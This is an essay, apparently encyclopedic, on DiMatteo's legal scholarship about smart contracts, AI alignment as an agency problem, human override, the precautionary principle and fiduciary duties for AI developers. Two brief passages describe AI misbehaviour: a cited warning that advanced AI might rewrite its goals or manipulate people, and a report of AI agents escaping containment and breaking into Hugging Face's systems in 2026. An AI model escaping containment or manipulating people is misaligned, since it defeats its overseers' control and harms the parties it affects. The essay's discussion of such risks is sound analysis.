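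DiMatteo and colleagues call the escape from law an illusion. They argue mainly that no contract is complete, because people can't foresee everything, they have different information, and negotiating over every possibility would cost too much. Courts fill the gaps with implied terms such as good faith. Translating an incomplete agreement into code leaves the same gaps and removes some of the flexible language that parties use to deal with them. For example, a program has no precise way to decide whether someone used "best efforts".

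They connect this to an old dispute over how to read contracts. Formalists want courts to stick to the written words, while contextualists also look at earlier dealings and trade customs. DiMatteo had long been a contextualist, and he and his co-editors regard smart contracts as formalism taken further. They cite Lisa Bernstein's research on the American cotton industry, where traders rely on custom, their own arbitrators and fear of a bad reputation. Her research is good evidence that context matters, but it also shows an industry managing largely without state contract law. A community of people exercising judgment replaced the courts there, and code alone does not provide that judgment.

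The incompleteness argument shows that disputes will arise, but not that anyone will take them to court. For small, standard payments, people may reasonably accept an occasional wrong result in return for speed and low cost. The editors concede part of this, saying that blockchain can make up for a lack of trust between strangers online and may help with claims across borders. The remedies article also recommends built-in measures where ordinary remedies are impractical. Their remaining claim is that a party who can reach a court may still ask it to undo what the code has done, which is convincing but more modest than calling the whole idea an illusion.

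Their claim that converting complex contracts into code would be "a disaster" concerned the technology of the time. In his part of the remedies article, DiMatteo had already discussed Casey and Niblett's "self-driving contracts", in which the parties agree only on broad objectives and AI works out the specific terms as events unfold. Such a contract could adapt to changed circumstances, which removes much of the objection about rigidity. He wrote that these contracts did not yet exist, but that they might force lawyers to rethink consent, mistake and unconscionability.

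They would also create a misalignment problem, because the AI might adjust the contract according to values that the parties do not share. DiMatteo took this point from Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, who had compared AI alignment to the economic problem of getting an agent to act in someone else's interest. He also cited their warning that a very advanced system might rewrite its own goals or manipulate people. The handbook's contributors mostly saw no urgent need to regulate ordinary smart contracts and wanted targeted rules only for online platforms. But DiMatteo thought AI that could act independently of the parties would require new rules, both in private law and from governments.

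## DiMatteo's writing on AI, from 2020 to 2025

In November 2020 DiMatteo gave a talk on AI, law, society and ethics for the Fulbright Commission. His University of Florida CV also lists a 2021 publication with almost the same title from the commission in Bulgaria, where he had held his 2012 award. Later in 2021 he and five colleagues published *The Cambridge Handbook of Lawyering in the Digital Age*, about legal tech, which is software that does part of a lawyer's work or helps with it. In the opening chapter, "Lawyering in the Digital Age", DiMatteo, Janssen and colleagues (2021) wrote that automated systems and AI had radically changed the legal landscape. The handbook's cautious advice is that lawyers should weigh the fear that technology will take over their industry against the chance to offer more services. DiMatteo also co-wrote the last chapter, "Road Forward: Promise and Danger".

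That book dealt with AI as a tool in one profession. A year later, he addressed the larger question of whether people can keep control of AI.

### "The Promise of Disruption"

DiMatteo states his views most fully in *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the opening chapter of the handbook on AI, law and ethics that he edited with Poncibò and Cannarsa. The chapter is fifteen pages long and also introduces the rest of the book, so some large claims get only a sentence or two.

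He begins with industrialization, which gradually put blacksmiths out of work and created a demand for welders. He thinks this kind of disruption has been good for humanity overall. Industrialization also led to climate change, but he argues that richer countries could have avoided or reduced the damage with enough political will. He draws the same lesson for AI. He thinks nobody can prevent advanced AI, and that governments should encourage it even if they could delay it. He mentions "strong utilitarian and deontological arguments" for this, meaning arguments based on good consequences and on moral duty, but develops only the utilitarian ones, pointing to what AI might do about poverty, pandemics and climate change. He concludes that governments should retrain workers whose skills become obsolete, and that developers should design AI so that it never threatens human existence.

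He doesn't argue for the claim that advanced AI is inevitable, and one of his comparisons counts against it. He likens superintelligence to human cloning, which countries have condemned despite possible benefits such as growing replacement organs. If the comparison is good, governments might be able to hold back some kinds of AI too. He does say that profit will tempt some companies to build systems the law prohibits, just as secret laboratories may try to clone people, but that supports only the weaker claim that a ban would not stop everyone.

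### When law arrives too late

Law usually reacts to events, and DiMatteo thinks this delay has mostly been useful because early regulation can stifle a new technology. He gives the example of the internet, which libertarians wanted to leave alone, while traditionalists wanted specific laws against its unknown dangers. The libertarians won and the internet flourished. Only later did lawmakers respond to the power of social media companies and big data, with measures such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

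He argues that the same delay could be disastrous with AI. Most writers use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, but DiMatteo defines it by human control instead of ability. He uses the word for AI that makes decisions independently while humans can still intervene, and "super-superintelligence" for the stage at which they no longer can. He argues that a law passed after that stage would be futile, so legislators must at some point get ahead of the technology.

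To show that law can move this way, he draws an analogy to the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's argument that species evolve in bursts rather than at a steady pace. The analogy supports only his point about speed, because DiMatteo is asking legislators to act in anticipation of a danger they have never met, and species don't evolve that way.

### AI as a disloyal manager

DiMatteo compares the alignment problem, which he had already raised about self-driving contracts, to the agency problem in company law. Shareholders own a company but directors and managers run it, and managers may serve their own interests, for example by overpaying themselves or buying other firms for prestige. In the alignment problem, an AI system makes a decision that it "believes" is best for a person, but the person would have decided differently.

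The comparison is partly apt, because in both cases someone hands over decisions without being able to specify all of them in advance or watch how each one is made. However, the system DiMatteo describes works toward the person's interests but has the person's values wrong, so it resembles an honest director with bad judgment more than a greedy one. American courts rarely second-guess a business decision that a director made in good faith, so company law offers the least help in the kind of case he describes.

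The remedies don't transfer easily to software either. Shareholders can vote directors out, sue them or tie their pay to the share price, and these remedies work because directors want money and fear liability. Software owns nothing and can't pay damages, so the law has to act on the people who build and use it. DiMatteo gives the comparison only a few lines in 2022 and doesn't pursue this difference.

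### Old doctrines first, special rules later

DiMatteo expects existing law to be enough for the early stages of AI. He takes two approaches to new technology from Roger Brownsword, a law professor at King's College London. The coherentist approach fits new facts into existing legal categories. American lawyers did this when they used trespass, one of the oldest claims in the common law, against people who encroached on someone else's bandwidth. In the regulatory-instrumentalist approach, lawmakers first decide which policy goals to pursue and which values to protect, then write rules to suit.

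If a bank's AI turns down a loan application, a coherentist would ask whether the law on discrimination or negligence already covers the case. A regulatory instrumentalist would instead ask which lending decisions a society wants banks to automate.

DiMatteo wants courts to keep applying familiar concepts such as contract, property and agency to AI, but to discuss openly what purpose those concepts serve there. When the concepts reach their limits, he wants legislatures to pass special rules. This is sensible, but it gives legislatures little help in deciding when to act. He writes that efficiency must yield to democracy and human dignity at that point, but people disagree about whether it should.

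DiMatteo discusses a more practical Israeli ethics report, which matches the form of regulation to the risk. High-risk activities call for legislation and other controls in advance, while standards and self-regulation can be enough for low-risk ones. The report also compares a central AI body, which would produce consistent policy but might overregulate, with separate bodies for each industry, which could experiment more but without uniform rules.

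### Human control and safeguards in the design

DiMatteo's firmest rule is that AI must not be totally autonomous. People must be able to monitor and overturn its decisions, partly because AI lacks human empathy and experience, and partly because advanced systems are hard to understand or predict. He is especially worried about AI in government. He thinks handing public decisions to a machine would diminish human dignity, though it may be tempting because democracies are often wasteful and corrupt, while a machine would be efficient and impossible to bribe.

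He also cites the psychologist Daniel Kahneman for the view that AI can master deliberate reasoning but not intuition. This was nearly backward even in 2022, when neural networks were better at quick pattern recognition than at careful reasoning. But DiMatteo's argument doesn't depend on Kahneman's view. He says autonomous systems could still take away people's ability to step in even if Kahneman is right.

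Much of the chapter reviews soft law, meaning guidelines and recommendations that influence conduct but aren't binding. DiMatteo singles out a 2019 recommendation from the Council of Europe's human rights commissioner that AI should always remain under human control, even when it can make decisions independently. He believes this would largely remove the fear of an AI takeover. That is too optimistic, because requiring people to keep control of AI doesn't give them the means to do so. An official who has to approve hundreds of automated decisions an hour can in theory overturn any of them, but will examine very few.

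His answer to part of this problem is regulation by design, in which developers would build legal and ethical requirements into a system from the start, as companies already do when they design a product to comply with the GDPR. An expert group set up by the European Commission suggested giving developers a list of behaviors a system must always follow and a list of behaviors it must never show. A medical system, for example, might have a built-in rule against changing a prescription without a doctor's approval.

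Such lists work when someone can describe the forbidden conduct precisely. The same experts also asked for safeguards against any unintended adverse impact, a request DiMatteo rightly dismisses as "specious and without meaningful content". But he also says that advanced AI is hard to predict, so developers are unlikely to think of every dangerous action beforehand.

DiMatteo writes that if design and supervision fail, governments may in the long term have to prohibit further development of truly autonomous AI as a last resort.

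### Precaution or encouragement?

DiMatteo bases the case for acting early on the precautionary principle. He quotes the 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not postpone cost-effective measures because full scientific certainty is lacking. He then restates the principle "more simply" as the rule that no one should take an action whose consequences are uncertain and potentially dangerous. He adds that a technology that might endanger human dignity, human rights or democracy should be illegal despite its benefits.

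This is a much stricter rule. Under the Rio text, governments can't use uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but they can choose which measures to take and must consider cost. In DiMatteo's version, uncertainty is a reason for a ban, the danger need not be serious or irreversible, and benefits are not considered. His version would have justified banning the early internet, which he thinks governments were right to leave alone.

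The legal scholar Cass Sunstein notes that the precautionary principle comes in many versions, all of which ask regulators to guard against harms that may never occur. Technology Liberation Front's *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), which quotes him, argues that nearly all of them treat innovation as "guilty until proven innocent". This is a fair criticism of DiMatteo's restatement, but much less so of the Rio text. According to an article in Lawfare, a narrower version has wide support among scholars of regulation. It lets policymakers choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when a technology creates a real risk of catastrophe and nobody can calculate the odds. That could justify strict rules for AI that might escape human control, without banning everything that might affect privacy or elections.

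DiMatteo ends the chapter by summarizing John McGinnis's contribution, *The Folly of Regulating against AI's Existential Threat* (2022), which rejects precaution for AI altogether. McGinnis argues that regulators can't tell which lines of research are dangerous, particularly when the risks are neither imminent nor probable. He adds that a national ban might give rogue states an advantage, and that an international ban would fail because no country can verify what researchers in another are doing. He would instead subsidize AI that poses no existential threat, because this would also teach people about the dangers. He made much the same case in *Accelerating AI* (2010), which called for government support for "friendly AI" and dismissed both regulating the technology and giving it up as infeasible.

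DiMatteo calls McGinnis's argument "eloquent" and similar to his own. In his closing summary, he writes, without attributing the view to anyone, that the precautionary principle should not apply to AI and that governments should fund AI and pass "facilitative" rules. He may only be reporting McGinnis's view there, but he raises no objection and doesn't mention that he relied on the principle himself ten pages earlier.

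Governments could reconcile the two positions by funding AI now and banning fully autonomous systems later, since McGinnis opposes regulating existential risk now and DiMatteo agrees that people have exaggerated the present dangers. But McGinnis's point about verification would apply just as strongly to a later ban, and DiMatteo's only reply to secret development is more extensive monitoring. Waiting would also mean the delay that DiMatteo warned about.

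DiMatteo's argument works better with the Rio text than with his restatement of it. Research on safe AI, a requirement for human override and better-trained regulators could all count as cost-effective measures against serious harm, and McGinnis wants to subsidize something close to the first. Winter and Bullock (2026) similarly argue in *Radical Optionality* that governments should avoid overregulating in the short term while building up their ability to act. DiMatteo comes close to this when he urges regulators to use today's AI to develop the expertise they will need for tomorrow's. This Rio-based version of his position is probably the most coherent, but it is incompatible with a rule that bans whatever is uncertain and potentially dangerous.

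DiMatteo also wrote that superintelligence "may be decades away". By his own definition it arrived about four years later, since by late 2026 AI agents were making long series of decisions independently while people could usually still step in, though not always in time. LawAI (2026) reports that in July OpenAI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It adds that Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also disclosed serious containment failures that summer.

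Tania Sourdin, an Australian law professor, reviewed the handbook in *Cambridge Handbook of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published in the journal *Prometheus*. She congratulated the editors on "an outstanding book that provides much food for thought". Cambridge University Press chose that line for its sales page, so it doesn't show whether she also had criticisms. The page also carries endorsements from Brownsword and from Ugo Pagallo of the University of Turin. Both are experts, but both have ties to the editors. Pagallo is at the same university as Poncibò, and DiMatteo had already published Brownsword's work in the smart contracts handbook.

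### Consumers and virtual worlds

DiMatteo's next chapter on AI returned to lawyers, this time from the client's perspective. In October 2022 he spoke on consumers, AI and lawyers at the University of Galway, where Geraint Howells, one of his co-editors on the consumer law handbook, is based. Infantino and DiMatteo (2024), in *AI, Lawyers, and Consumers*, ask how far legal AI could replace human lawyers, whether its providers and the lawyers who use it should owe consumers new duties, and how professional ethics will affect the AI systems that law firms develop for themselves. These questions matter most for small claims. A consumer with a faulty washing machine may be able to afford an AI tool but not a lawyer, and if the tool is wrong, it may be unclear who is responsible for the advice.

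The handbook's opening chapter, *AI and Consumers* (2024), is a plea not to sacrifice consumer rights, many of them recent and hard-won, to technological development. In a 2025 review of a different book, Bell listed this handbook, the lawyering handbook and the 2022 AI handbook among ten Cambridge volumes on AI and law, two of which were still forthcoming. He didn't assess any of the three handbooks.

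DiMatteo and Cannarsa wrote the chapter "Beyond the Universe" for their 2024 handbook on the metaverse, the shared virtual worlds in which people meet and trade. DiMatteo had lectured on the metaverse in Lyon in April 2023. The next month he spoke in Hong Kong about contract law "in the Era of Blockchain and the Metaverse", a title closer to his work on smart contracts than to his worries about superintelligence.

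### Lawyers' duties for AI developers

By 2025 DiMatteo's subject had changed from a future superintelligence to AI products already in use. Brownsword and DiMatteo (2025), in *The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology*, begin with the spread of generative AI such as ChatGPT. They observe that companies and governments agree that AI needs regulation but not on what framework would work.

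By then the EU had passed the AI Act, the kind of special legislation that DiMatteo expected in 2022. In *Technology's Self-Governance* (2025), Iris Eisenberger, one of the book's contributors, describes the Act as excessively complex and opaque, and argues that the EU's approach to technology is undermining its legal culture.

Taylor Green's review, *Technology, Governance, and Human Dignity* (2026), sets out the handbook's arguments and then evaluates them. Green is interested in how people whose technical knowledge keeps falling behind can learn fast enough to decide which values the law should protect.

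DiMatteo wrote his own chapter of *The Cambridge Handbook of the Governance of Technology* with Francisco de Elizalde of IE University in Madrid, according to the book's table of contents. Its working title in his 2024 CV was "LawTech Alternative to Human Lawyering". In May 2024 he was due to speak in London on "Human Lawyering as AI Governance". The chapter was published in 2025 as *Governance of Lawyering and Lawyering Governance of AI*. Judging by the titles, his focus moved from technology that might replace lawyers to using lawyers' rules to govern technology.

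DiMatteo and de Elizalde argue that people who create, develop and operate AI are becoming professionals, and that the law should treat them as such. Professional codes like those for lawyers would guide their work. These professionals would also be subject to fiduciary law, which governs people trusted to look after others' interests. A duty of care would require them to design safe systems. A duty of loyalty to customers, users and society would forbid systems that manipulate consumers or democratic government, and a duty of good faith would require them to create beneficial systems.

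DiMatteo's view has changed mainly on the role of ethical guidelines. In 2022 he treated them mostly as soft law and put his hopes in human control, design requirements and perhaps an eventual ban. Now he wants them to shape private law, the law under which people sue each other. A court could presumably use a professional code to decide whether a developer had been careless. He still expects a mixture of soft law, existing law and new regulation. The proposal also makes his earlier comparison with company law more useful, because American law describes company directors' duties in the same terms of care, loyalty and good faith, and a developer, unlike an AI system, has money and a reputation to lose.

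The duty of loyalty is the hardest to apply. A lawyer normally puts the client first, with specific exceptions such as the duty not to present false evidence to a court. An AI developer would owe loyalty to several groups whose interests conflict. An advertiser may pay for a system because it is persuasive, while its users would rather be left alone. Society also can't hire a lawyer and sue. Lawyers' codes of conduct have force because the authorities can take away a lawyer's license, but AI developers don't need a license.

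William Marks argues in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that whether fiduciary duties arise depends on how a company designs and markets a system, how the system presents itself and how people actually rely on it. A chatbot that invites patients to trust it like a doctor might create such duties, while a spelling checker probably would not. DiMatteo and de Elizalde's proposal is simpler because it bases the duties on the developer's profession, but it would impose the same duty of loyalty on the makers of both products.
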